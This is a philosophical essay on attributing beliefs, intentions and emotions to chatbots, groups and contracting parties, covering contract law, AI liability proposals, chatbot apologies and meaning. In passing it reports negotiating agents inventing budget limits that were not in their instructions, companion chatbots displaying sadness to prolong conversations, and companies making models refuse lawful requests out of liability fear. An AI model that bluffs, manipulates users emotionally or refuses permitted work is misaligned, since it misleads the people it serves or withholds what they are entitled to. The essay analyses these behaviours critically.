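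Peters thinks a newcomer to chatbots may be innocent in this sense. Suppose an expert tells her the system isn't conscious, but she can't imagine how anything without a mind could talk so well. Believing it is conscious at least gives her an explanation and the confidence to go on exploring. A bereaved or isolated person may be innocent too, if the belief that someone understands him keeps him talking about his life and remembering it. Peters adds that the harms of a delusion may far outweigh such benefits, and that people with delusions should get help from mental-health experts.

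People who know roughly how chatbots work but avoid thinking about it because that makes their conversations more fun are not innocent. Neither is an engineer who understands the evidence but believes otherwise because it suits the business. Peters considers both blameworthy because they have neglected a duty to think critically and have no excuse. Lacking innocence isn't enough for blame, since someone fooled by a manipulative design may gain nothing from the belief and still not be at fault.

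Peters is perhaps too generous to the newcomer, since a belief that makes her confident while giving her the wrong explanation may also stop her from looking for a better one. The verdicts on biased belief and delusion also assume that there is strong evidence against consciousness in current chatbots, and would need revising if that changed. But the list shows how little we can tell about a speaker's attitude from her words alone. Fictionalists describe imaginative affirmation and instrumentalists describe acceptance, but people with any of the other eight attitudes could say the same sentence.

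### When as-if talk is justified

Three conditions seem to separate the chess designer's remark from less defensible ones.

1. The description predicts better than rivals that are about as easy to use.
2. The speaker would withdraw the literal claim if asked.
3. Nobody draws conclusions about feeling or sincerity from it.

The first condition is that nothing equally convenient works better than the attribution. An as-if attribution isn't asserted as true, so its usefulness has to justify it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that when language models refer to something by a new name, we can explain this more easily by attributing beliefs and intentions to them than by describing how they are built. That may be so, but a full description of a model's workings is hard to use, and we also have to compare the attribution with alternatives that are as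 easy to use as it is.

A villager might say that the simple program at the permit office doesn't like people from the river villages. She could say more accurately, and just as briefly, that it refuses any form with a river-village address. From this she can infer that a villager who moves into town will get a permit, whereas talk of dislike suggests that the program might hold a grudge. So the as-if attribution of dislike isn't justified, even though everyone understands it without believing it.

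The second condition separates as-if talk from belief. A speaker who insists that the program really does dislike villagers is making a literal claim and must defend it with evidence. A speaker can withdraw the claim without denying it. The chess designer, for example, could say, "I don't know whether it thinks anything, but it will bring its queen out."

The third condition is necessary because successfully predicting what an agent does may not show whether it feels anything. If the chess program felt proud of its queen but made the same moves, the designer's remark would be just as useful. People other than the speaker may also draw the conclusions. According to Peters, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika advertises it as an "empathetic friend" that cares, but says elsewhere on its website that it is not sentient. The company has withdrawn the literal claim, as the second condition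 requires, but customers may reasonably think that something that cares about them has feelings. A speaker can't prevent every misunderstanding, so it is fairer to count only the conclusions the speaker should expect people to draw.

### A user who slides into belief

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to help him write letters. When it suggests a chatty tone for a letter to his bank, he says, "It thinks I'm writing to my sister." He is justified in talking as if the chatbot had this belief, because doing so lets him predict that it will go on to suggest family news and that telling it about the bank will solve the problem, and he draws no other conclusions.

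After a month he is telling the program about his garden, and says that it loves hearing about his tomatoes. If a neighbour asked, he would laugh and say that it's only a program. But "it asks about whatever I mention" would predict its replies better, since it would ask just as warmly about his gutters. He no longer meets the first condition, because the remark's usefulness for prediction no longer justifies it. He is now playing make-believe for its own sake, which is a good enough reason to play. Nobody has been misled yet, and there may be no harm in it.

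Then he spends a week in hospital. He imagines the chatbot waiting for him, feels guilty, and apologises to it when he gets home. Krueger and Roberts (2024) think that dealing with such systems involves an elaborate make-believe, and their *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* discusses what people imagine artificial agents are doing when nobody is looking at them. He would still tell the neighbour that it's only a program, and would mean it, so he still meets the second condition. But he is already treating the chatbot as something he could hurt, so he no longer meets the third. Peters points out that what people sincerely say about chatbots can conflict with reactions such as guilt after insulting one.

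By winter he tells the neighbour that the chatbot really does miss him, and he will not take the claim back. He stopped meeting the second of the three conditions last. If his family had asked him every week whether he believed that the chatbot had feelings, his answers would have reassured them until it was too late to be much use. They would have learned more by noticing whether he apologised to it or stayed at home to keep it company.

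He may be epistemically innocent, if he is lonely enough and the belief helps him keep hold of his memories. That would be a reason not to blame him, but it wouldn't support the belief that the chatbot misses him. He also can't defend the belief by pointing out how well he predicts what the chatbot will say. When he mentions in spring that he has sown his tomatoes, it will ask how they are doing, and he could have predicted that without supposing that it had missed him.

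## Attitudes attributed to groups and imputed by law

A court can hold that a man is liable for breaking a contract although most of its judges think he isn't, and a farmer may have to sell his farm because he seemed serious about selling it, although he was joking. Judges and buyers act on these attributions in earnest, even when no individual holds the attitude. This differs from the as-if talk that helps chess players predict a program. Whether the court holds the man liable depends on how its members decide things together, so the claim that it does is true or false. What the farmer owes depends on what is fair to the buyer who believed him, and he would owe it even if he proved that he had been joking.

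### Three judges and a contract

Suppose that a man is liable if and only if he had a valid contract and his conduct breached it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, consider three judges who vote like this:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each judge is consistent. If they vote only on liability, they find the man not liable by two votes to one. If they vote on the two premises and derive the verdict from the results, they find him liable, since a majority accepts each premise. The court then reaches a judgement that most of its members reject, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

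All the members may even reject what the group concludes. In another example, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The sacrifice is worth making if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but two of the three accept each premise. If the company reasons from the majority view on each premise, it will conclude that the sacrifice is worth making, which none of its members believes.

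A different voting rule would not necessarily help. List and Pettit prove that no rule can guarantee a rational set of collective judgements if it allows members to hold any consistent views, gives their votes equal weight, and decides every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. The case of the three judges shows why. Exactly two judges accept each of the propositions "there was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "there was not both a valid contract and a breach". A rule that treats all judges alike and all propositions alike must therefore accept all three or none. If the court accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none but must still take a side on each, it has to hold that there was both a valid contract and a breach while denying that there was a valid contract.

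A group that wants to be consistent must therefore be ready to overrule most of its members on either a premise or the conclusion. The court could let the man go and withdraw its finding that the contract was valid, but it would then be rejecting a premise that two judges accept.

Groups that make a series of decisions face the same problem. Suppose a party's members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September they have to decide whether to cut other spending. If they treat this as a separate question, the party may end up with incompatible promises. If they treat the earlier votes as binding, the party's view may depend more on those votes than on what its members now think.

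Someone who wants to predict what such a party will do next may learn more from its past announcements than from polling its members. For an interpretivist, this is a reason to say that the party itself has beliefs. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes a test of a similar claim about the US Supreme Court. When the Court faces a discursive dilemma, its opinion may state premises that only a minority of the justices supported. The test is whether later cases give those premises as much weight as reasons that a majority supported. If they do, the Court seems to have views of its own. If the majority's reasons carry more weight, the views of the Court's members can explain the Court's view. This is a good test of whose views matter to later judges, but the way others treat a court's opinions may not settle whether the court believes them.

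### An association friendlier than its members

Anderson and Pildes propose that a group has a mental state if and only if its members are "jointly committed to expressing" that state "as a body". They take the idea of joint commitment from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert.

Suppose snow buries a street and each neighbour starts digging. Even if they all know what the others are doing and avoid throwing snow where someone has just cleared it, they are not yet digging out the street together, because any of them could go indoors and the others would have no right to complain. They dig together once each has openly shown that they are willing to join in if the others will. Each then has a claim on the rest, and a neighbour who leaves owes them an explanation.

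Belief works in a similar way on this account. Two people at a bus stop discuss dark clouds. One expects rain, the other says the clouds only look dark because the sun is setting, and the first nods and says "Oh". The pair now believes that it isn't going to rain. If one of them then recommends an umbrella, the remark will make no sense unless he first reopens the question, perhaps by mentioning thunder.

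In one example, every member of a neighbours' association dislikes one resident of the street. For the sake of neighbourliness, they jointly commit not to let personal dislikes guide what the association does, and it invites him to its parties. Anderson and Pildes conclude that the association does not dislike him and may even be friendly to him, although none of its members is.

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, insisted that there is no collective personality that acts. On his view, only the neighbours have minds, and "the association is friendly" is shorthand for something about them. Anderson and Pildes can agree that the association has no mind of its own. But they claim that the shorthand can't refer to the neighbours' private feelings, since each feels dislike, and that it has to refer to what they have committed themselves to do together. An individualist can accept this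 too, and say that a full account of the neighbours' commitments leaves nothing out. But that account would include the facts that make the statement about the association true.

A more serious difficulty is that Anderson and Pildes themselves include emotions among the dispositions that make up an attitude towards a person, and nobody in the association feels any warmth for this man. The boy who said "I'm sorry" to his sister committed himself to regret without having any. One could say that the neighbours have likewise committed themselves to friendliness without there being any.

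The difference is that we can compare the boy's commitment with his own feelings, whereas an association has no private feelings that could contradict its public ones. Its conduct can contradict them, however. If the neighbours invite the man but also agree that nobody will talk to him for more than a minute, the association is not friendly after all, so evidence could refute the attribution. But "friendly" describes only how the association treats him and what it counts as a reason, so he can rely on it for invitations but should probably not expect its members to visit him in hospital.

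The same reasoning applies to less pleasant attitudes. Suppose the permit office's rulebook comes from a town council whose members all like the river villagers. To please the other traders, they have agreed that the council will give no weight to the villagers' livelihoods. The council disregards the villagers, although no councillor does so in private life. The clerk who applies the rule acts on the council's attitude, not his own. If the villagers said "The town doesn't care about us", that would be true in one sense, whatever anyone in the town feels. It would be false if the council had copied the rule from another town without ever discussing it, even though the villagers would lose the same permits.

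### The Zehmers' farm

*Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954) is a well-known American case of imputed intention. According to the opinion, A. H. Zehmer was drinking with W. O. Lucy on 20 December 1952 when he wrote a note agreeing to sell Lucy the Ferguson farm, 471.6 acres in Dinwiddie County, Virginia, for $50,000. Zehmer and his wife Ida both signed it. Zehmer later testified that he was "high as a Georgia pine" and that he and Lucy had only been bluffing to see who could talk biggest. When he asked his wife to sign, he whispered that it was a joke, so that Lucy wouldn't hear.

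Lucy read the note, put it in his pocket and offered $5 to seal the bargain. Zehmer refused the money and, by his own account, said then that the whole thing was a joke and that he had no intention of selling. Lucy left insisting that he had bought the farm. The next day he arranged for his brother to put up half the money, and the day after that he hired a lawyer to examine the title. By Lucy's account, Zehmer first told him on the following night that he wasn't going to sell.

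The Lucy brothers sued for the farm, and Virginia's highest court ruled in their favour. The judges doubted that Zehmer had been joking, partly because he remembered the evening in detail despite claiming to have been very drunk. But they held that he was bound even if he had been joking, because the men had discussed the terms at length, there was a signed note, and Lucy reasonably took it seriously. The court therefore imputed to Zehmer the intention that his words and acts would reasonably convey.

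This is the objective theory of contract, which is much older than the Zehmers' note. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), Justice Blackburn said that if a man behaves so that a reasonable person would believe he was agreeing to the other side's terms, and the other side enters the contract in that belief, he is bound as if he had intended to agree. In *Hotchkiss v. National City Bank* (1911), the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a contract has "nothing to do with the personal, or individual, intent of the parties". As Shepley's *Mutual Assent in Simple Contracts* recounts, Hand added that a party would still be bound by the usual meaning of his words even if "twenty bishops" proved that he had meant something else. Such remarks gave Hand a reputation as a zealot for the theory, though *Learned Hand and the Objective Theory of Contract Interpretation* concludes that his approach was more modern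 than that reputation suggests.

### Why courts do this, and where they stop

The most common reason for the objective theory is reliance. Lucy found a partner and hired a lawyer because he believed Zehmer. Blackburn drew on *Freeman v Cooke* (1848), which held that someone who causes another person to believe something and act on it can't later deny it in court. Shepley correctly objects that this principle, known as estoppel, protects only people who have already acted to their detriment, whereas a contract can bind before anyone has lost anything. But reliance still matters, because if Zehmer could back out until Lucy had spent money, Lucy would be foolish to spend any. The objective theory makes it safe to rely on a promise by protecting people before they have relied on it.

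Difficulty of proof is another reason to hold people to their words, but it can't be the whole justification. Anyone who regretted a bargain could claim to have been joking, and a judge can't directly observe what he intended. Yet Hand would have held the man to his words despite the bishops' testimony, which was presumably reliable. A more ordinary example is an offer sent by post. If someone mails an offer, changes his mind and mails a withdrawal, the other party can still accept until the withdrawal arrives. The person who made the offer is then bound, even if his letter proves beyond doubt that he no longer wanted the contract when the other party accepted it.

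A better supplement to reliance is that people have some control over the signals they give. Zehmer could have prevented the misunderstanding by whispering loudly enough to be heard. *The Objective Test* (2016) describes an executive of a company that made punchboards, a gambling device, who told a state commission that he would pay $100,000 to anyone who found a crooked one. The audience laughed. A bartender named Barnes then brought in a crooked board and asked for the money. The court upheld his claim because a reasonable person could have taken the offer as a way of promoting punchboards. The laughter shows that speakers don't fully control how people take their remarks, but the executive had much more control than Barnes did.

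A sender has less control over what the recipient reads when a telegraph company garbles the message. The legal scholar Samuel Williston, whose arguments Shepley sets out, nevertheless cited contracts made through inaccurate telegrams and interpreters as support for the objective theory. The sender could not have prevented that particular mistake, though one can defend Williston's view by saying that the sender chose the telegraph. The argument is then about which of two innocent people should bear a loss.

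The University of Toronto's *The "Common Will" of Offer and Acceptance* finds a different justification in Kant, for whom legal right concerns how people's choices outwardly affect one another, regardless of their ends. On this view, the contract never depended on Zehmer's private wishes, so imputing an intention to him is not a substitute for finding out what he wanted. That would explain why the twenty bishops' testimony is irrelevant, but not why there are exceptions, several of which depend on what people actually believed.

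The main exception concerns a hearer who knows the truth. If Lucy had overheard the whisper, he couldn't have held Zehmer to the note. *Smith v Hughes* shows how exact this knowledge has to be. A farmer sold oats to a racehorse trainer after giving the trainer's manager a sample. The trainer refused them because they were new oats, and said the contract was for old ones. As the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) explains, the trainer could escape the contract if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats, but not if the farmer knew only that the trainer thought the oats were old. A seller may keep quiet about a buyer's poor judgement of the goods, but can't hold the buyer to a bargain he knows the buyer has misunderstood. The trial judge had not made this distinction clear to the jury, so the appeal court ordered a new trial.

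Hand made another exception for mistakes that both parties share. If Lucy and Zehmer had both used the name "Ferguson farm" for a different piece of land, neither would have relied on its usual meaning, so neither would have needed the objective theory's protection. Courts also look for actual intentions when conduct is ambiguous. Someone who returns a lost watch may want the reward or may simply be honest, and Shepley reports that most courts found a contract only if the finder acted to earn the reward.

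Criminal law often requires an actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making threats, the state must show that the person had some awareness that others could take the statements as threats. Juries usually have to infer this awareness from conduct, as the villager inferred contempt from the clerk's refusals. This is inference rather than imputation, because a defendant can rebut it by showing that he had no such awareness. Zehmer could not have saved his farm by showing that he had no intention of selling it.

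Corporate crime is harder to classify. American courts have sometimes added together what different employees know and treated the total as the company's knowledge, even if no employee knew all of it. Under the joint-commitment formula, the company would not normally believe the total, because its members have not committed themselves to it or used it as a premise. The courts impute the knowledge because a company could otherwise protect itself by keeping its employees ignorant of one another's work.

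### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and a company called B2C2 traded on it using software. Quoine supplied most of the exchange's standing orders itself, with a program that took its prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords without making the necessary changes to this program. The program lost access to outside prices, and orders on the exchange ran low. The exchange's automatic system then treated two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, as unable to repay, and bought ether for them at the best price available.

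B2C2's software set the price at about ten bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the going rate. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed nearly all of the software, had included an extreme price for the program to use if the exchange ran out of orders. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the buyers were mistaken. But no person at either company knew about the trades as they happened. The majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal reasoned that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, so judges should examine what its programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote it until the contracts were made. They asked whether he knew or ought to have known, when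 he wrote it, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake.

He wasn't. He thought such trades were unlikely and mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract. The majority also thought the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts, which put them in much the same position as the trainer who was wrong about his oats.

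Justice Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought if told what was happening that night. He found the answer obvious, since Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". He called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and said that parties who use them have not agreed to accept every result of a malfunction. The majority replied that traders who choose automatic contracts have given up the chance to take a last look at the terms.

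The majority mostly looked for what Boonen actually knew, while Mance would have imputed to B2C2 the knowledge that someone awake and watching would have had. The majority's approach is more faithful to the facts about Boonen, but it risks rewarding programmers who don't think about how their software might go wrong. The words "ought to have known" reduce that risk, but only if judges use them to demand some forethought.

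It is also unclear how far the approach extends. The programmer of a deterministic system can work out what it will do in a given situation. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law on Unilateral Mistakes in Singapore* discusses whose mental state matters when a company makes contracts through a system that isn't deterministic. A programmer who trained a language model to negotiate may know nothing about the particular offers it will make, so examining the programmer's mental state may reveal nothing relevant.

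### Three proposals for programs that learn

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that companies should not escape liability just because their programs lack intentions. They recommend two methods that courts already use. A court can ascribe an intention, for example by presuming that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it can apply an objective standard of conduct and ask whether the people who designed or used the program took reasonable care. In either case, people and companies bear the liability.

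Suppose someone asks a language model to list a neighbour's crimes, and it invents several. On this view, the court should ask whether the model's makers tested it and filtered its output as carefully as they reasonably could, much as it would examine the design of a faulty ladder. Asking whether the model lied would be pointless. A user who publishes the list is also responsible, because people who ask for damaging material ought to know that a model may make things up.

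Ayres and Balkin explain that the law sometimes protects human speakers by requiring actual intent, because people who fear punishment for innocent mistakes may keep quiet even when they have something valuable to say. A program has no liberty to protect and does not fear lawsuits, but its makers do, and they may have it refuse lawful requests. People would then lose answers they wanted, which is a reason for judges to be careful about how much caution they demand.

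Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, go further in calling a program's conduct intentional. They treat legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. On their view, a court could treat a program's conduct as intentional under one legal doctrine without making the program a legal person, and could trace responsibility to the people who built or deployed it. In criminal law, they think a court should not ascribe a guilty mind to a program, though it might convict a human being who recklessly released one.

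They support the proposal with two experiments. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a working server while the researchers caused failures, for instance by withholding file permissions. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents made up budget limits that weren't in their instructions. These results are useful evidence of what a company should expect if it sends such an agent to negotiate. They support holding the company to the agent's bluffs whether or not the agent intended to deceive anyone.

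Gervais and Nay list five factors for deciding when to treat a program's conduct as intentional: how far it acts on its own initiative, whether it persists in a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. Persistence can be evidence of a goal, but opacity can't, because failing to understand how a program works is no reason to think it meant to do what it did. Opacity may be a good reason to make the company explain itself or pay. The list therefore combines signs of intention with reasons for imputing intention, and a court that used the list should make clear which kind it was relying on.

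Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a "permeable legal fiction" that would let courts look through a program to the people behind it. In their example, a user asks a program for a report on market trends. The program creates several others, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user didn't ask for that, the developer can say that the program has lawful uses, and nobody can sue the programs. Mukherjee and Chang would have the court map how each person and program contributed, and use three features of the programs as evidence of human fault:

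1. What a program is built to pursue stands in for intent. A program rewarded for getting round copyright protection points to a developer who wanted that, while one rewarded for holding users' attention at any cost may point only to recklessness.
2. What it can predict stands in for foresight. If its own logs warned that an action was risky, the developer can't easily claim that no one could have foreseen the harm.
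3. Its safeguards stand in for care. The court can compare the cost of better ones with the likely harm, using a formula that Learned Hand devised in another case.

This is a sensible list of documents for a lawyer to request. But a program may learn to pursue something its developers didn't want, and then its goals are poor evidence of theirs. Under the proposal, what a model has absorbed from its training data also counts towards what its developer should have known. Since a model may have trained on a large part of the internet, a court that took this literally would expect developers to have foreseen almost everything.

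| Approach | What the court examines | Who bears the attribution | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal | What the programmer knew or ought to have known | The company that traded through the software | Nobody may have relevant knowledge about a system that learns. |
| Ayres and Balkin | Foreseeable consequences, or whether people took reasonable care | Designers, deployers and users | Companies may block lawful and useful output. |
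| Gervais and Nay | The program's conduct, design and setting | The people and companies on whose behalf it acts | Readers may mistake a reason for liability for evidence of intention. |
| Mukherjee and Chang | The program's goals, predictions and safeguards | Whichever people the evidence leads back to | The program's features may misrepresent what its makers wanted or knew. |

### When imputation is fair

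Changing the facts of *Lucy v. Zehmer* shows what makes the result acceptable. If a stranger had forged Zehmer's signature, Lucy would have believed in the sale just as firmly, but taking the farm would have been unfair because Zehmer had no control over the note. If Lucy had heard the whisper, he would have had no reasonable belief to protect. If the state had imprisoned Zehmer for plotting to deceive Lucy merely because a reasonable person would have thought he was, it would have punished him for a plan he may never have made. And if Zehmer had signed on behalf of a company with no property, Lucy would have won his lawsuit but recovered nothing.

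Imputing an attitude to someone therefore seems fair when:

1. they had a reasonable chance to control the conduct or signals on which the imputation rests;
2. other people reasonably relied on those signals, or needed protection from that conduct, and did not know the truth;
3. the consequence is one that a person can justly bear without having held the attitude, such as keeping a bargain or paying for damage;
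4. it falls on someone who can bear it and who has a chance to dispute the facts.

The conditions allow for degrees. Mukherjee and Chang recount that Roman law made a master fully liable for business that a slave did on his orders. If the slave had only been managing a fund that the master had set aside, the master was liable only up to the value of the fund. A similar rule might suit a company that gives a program a budget and lets it negotiate, at least if the people dealing with the program know the limit. If they don't, the company has less reason to object to liability beyond the budget.

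A town that installs a language agent in its permit office could meet all four conditions. It chooses the agent, can test it, and can pay the villagers for lost trade. A judge might fairly treat the town as if it had meant to exclude the villagers, even if no one told the agent to exclude them. Imputing the intention to the agent alone would fail the fourth condition, because the agent owns nothing it could use to compensate anyone. Imputing contempt to the town's programmer and dismissing her as a bigot would fail the third condition.

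None of these attributions is evidence about a mind. Zehmer would have lost his farm whether he was serious or joking, so someone who already knows what he said and did should not change their opinion of what he intended just because the court imputed an intention to him. With the neighbours' association, it would make sense to investigate further, because what its members have agreed and how it treats the man could show that it isn't friendly. A villager who cites the judge's ruling as proof that the language agent wanted to keep her out misunderstands what the judge decided. Under the same rule, the judge could have ruled against the town if a few lines of code had checked her address against a list instead.

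## What machine speech and machine decisions express

The villagers will have to deal with the town's language agent long before any judge rules on what the town intended. The agent says it is sorry and turns them away. Suppose that no machine holds attitudes of any kind. The agent's apology is then a conventional sign given without regret, and its refusal is conduct without contempt. The boy who kicked his sister also apologised without regret, and the rulebook clerk refused people without contempt. But both have other attitudes, and people can demand an explanation from either, so what is true of them may not be true of an agent that has no attitudes at all.

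### Apologies

A user opened a conversation with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot by saying that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this could be, and that the user's trust was important to it. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that such a reply carries no more weight than a bank's recorded apology for keeping a caller on hold.

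They compare it with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the most serious kind, which has twelve typical features. Some concern what the apology says and who hears it. It states the facts, identifies each harm separately, names the moral principles that make the harms wrong, and reaches the victim. The other features concern the person apologising. That person must be responsible for the wrong and accept this, share the principles, recognise the victim as a moral agent, regret the wrong unconditionally, commit to reform and redress, and have the right intentions and emotions.

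Chatbots can word an apology fairly well. When a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon in a story was a man, it apologised for perpetuating a stereotype, which comes close to naming a principle. It also blamed a "subconscious bias", though it is a program with no mind. But better wording doesn't supply any of the features of an apology that depend on the apologiser.

Smith treats the list as an ideal, and many human apologies fall short of it too. Magnus and colleagues therefore add two arguments that chatbots don't apologise at all. One is that apologising requires first-person attitudes. When you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, not that you are. A chatbot has learned from a vast number of sentences containing "I", but the people who wrote them were talking about themselves, so the chatbot doesn't take responsibility for anything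 by producing more of them.

The other argument is that apologies repair relationships. Anyone who accepts an apology assumes that the other party is accountable and can decide to behave differently. Many chatbots carry nothing over from one conversation to the next, and even if a chatbot performs better after apologising, the improvement doesn't come from a change in attitude. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not anything went wrong.

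These arguments are persuasive, but the main problem may be that the user who lost $130 can't hold anyone to Copilot's words, rather than that the regret is missing. The boy had no regret either, but his sister could still hold him to what he said. A company could change this by promising to refund certain losses whenever its chatbot apologised for them. The apology would then be the company's, much as the recording on the telephone is the bank's. It wouldn't mean much, since nobody at the company would know what had happened, but the user could hold the company to it.

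Pretending that a chatbot is sorry doesn't help much. Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that pretending chatbots make assertions can be useful because it directs our attention to facts about the world. But pretending that a chatbot has apologised only adds to the story about the chatbot. They allow an exception for a chatbot that apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, since users could judge from its apologies how serious an error was. An error message could give users the same information without requiring them to imagine that the program felt bad.

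### Insults

Suppose the language agent calls a villager an old slur for people from the river. Should she take offence? Most people laugh when a parrot swears at them, because the parrot doesn't think badly of anyone. If an insult hurts us only by revealing that somebody despises us, a machine without attitudes can't insult anybody, so she shouldn't take offence.

But people also object to insults for reasons unrelated to the speaker's opinion of them. If Marques is right, a slur that nobody challenges can lead others in the queue to take it for granted that villagers deserve contempt, whether the speaker is a person or a program. The agent probably produces the slur because its training text contains sentences in which people used that word for villagers and meant it, so the slur did not come up by chance. She is therefore right to find the remark offensive and to demand that the town stop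 the agent from repeating it, though she would be wrong to wonder what she had done to make the agent despise her.

Personal criticism is different. If the agent tells her that her form is a disgrace, it holds no low opinion of the form, but the remark may still be accurate, and she may have good reason to be embarrassed by it. If the remark is inaccurate, she can shrug it off more easily than if a clerk had made it, because the clerk might go on believing it and tell his friends.

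### Displays of emotion

A child steps on a toy robot's foot, and the robot winces and sighs. Should the child say sorry? Díaz and Blatter, in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, start from the widely accepted view that displays of emotion are appeals to other people as well as signs of feeling. Crying is an appeal for help, shouting is a demand that others back off, and smiling is an invitation to join in.

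Díaz and Blatter argue that genuine emotion is neither sufficient nor necessary for us to have reason to respond to an emotional display in the way it calls for. A child who throws a tantrum because he can't have sweets for dinner is really angry, but his parents shouldn't serve sweets. Conversely, if engineers program a robot to frown and then attack whoever is nearest, anyone who sees it frown should get out of the way, whether or not it is angry.

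On their view, a display matters if it reliably goes with something else that gives us a reason to act. This is often behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner might show a sad face when its battery is low, and an owner who wants a clean floor has reason to put it on its charger. It may also be an evaluation. If developers trained an assistant on many people's moral judgements, and it sounded angry about something you said, you might have reason to reconsider your language.

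Feelings and wants would give us further reasons to respond to a machine's display. If the machine could suffer, responding might relieve its distress. Díaz and Blatter think it is indeterminate whether AI systems have feelings, but suggest that even a small chance gives us some reason for caution. They compare a machine's wants to those of a librarian whose angry look shows that she would like silence. Her wanting silence is itself a reason to be quiet. They think some AI systems already have goals that function as motivations, though they know of none whose goals concern a basic need such as companionship.

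If machines hold no attitudes, their displays express no wants or emotional feelings, and any evaluations they convey are only information about what people would think. The sad face on the vacuum cleaner then works like the warning light on a car's dashboard, a comparison Díaz and Blatter make. The owner who responds by putting the vacuum cleaner on its charger isn't comforting anyone, and a picture of an empty battery would have given him the same reason to do it. So we can have reasons to act on a machine's display without having reasons to treat it as a plea.

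This distinction matters when the display is designed to exploit us. Díaz and Blatter allow that an intention to manipulate people may be a reason not to respond. If a companion chatbot seems sad whenever a user says goodnight, and its makers profit from longer conversations, the user should end the conversation anyway. The child with the toy robot has a better reason to say sorry, because it is good to remain someone who notices signs of distress.

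### Whether the words mean anything

A wince doesn't need words, but an apology or a slur usually does, and some philosophers deny that a language model's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
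2. Large language models lack these attitudes.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

Anyone who assumes that machines hold no attitudes already accepts premise 2, so the dispute is about premise 1. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support premise 1 with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The object is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see. They think most people would judge that Sita has said something false. If so, the meaning of "bat" here depends on which kind of bat she had in mind, even though the other interpretation was more natural for her listeners.

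They then argue more generally that the same marks could belong to any number of possible languages, so something has to settle which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. They hold that a speaker's beliefs and intentions settle this, even if the speaker cannot put them into words.

The main reply is that a shared language supplies the meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a version from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. She can refer to Peano, despite knowing nothing true about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him, and language models also get their words from people.

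Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following Saul Kripke, that borrowing a word requires an intention to borrow it. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. That is true, but the owner has decided to use the name in a new way. It doesn't follow that a word loses its usual meaning when nobody has made such a decision.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopier preserves the meaning of a particular text, whereas a model composes new ones. They add that a model isn't sensitive to what English words mean, because it would learn to produce exactly the same strings if the words had different meanings but the same patterns. Their point about new texts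 is good. But a photocopier would also print the same shapes if the words meant something else, and its copies are still meaningful, so insensitivity to meaning can't be enough to make an output meaningless.

They also point out that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the word refers to an animal or sports equipment. This is true of the code that enters the model, but the model then combines that code with information about the surrounding words. Its internal activity can therefore differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket, although this difference doesn't amount to an intention.

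Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the outputs seem meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced them, which gives them an "ersatz" meaning. We might do the same if an ant crawling across the sand happened to leave a trail that looked like a sentence. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, nothing determines whether "bat" in the answer means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. This is hard to accept, because the question and the rest of the answer leave only one sensible interpretation.

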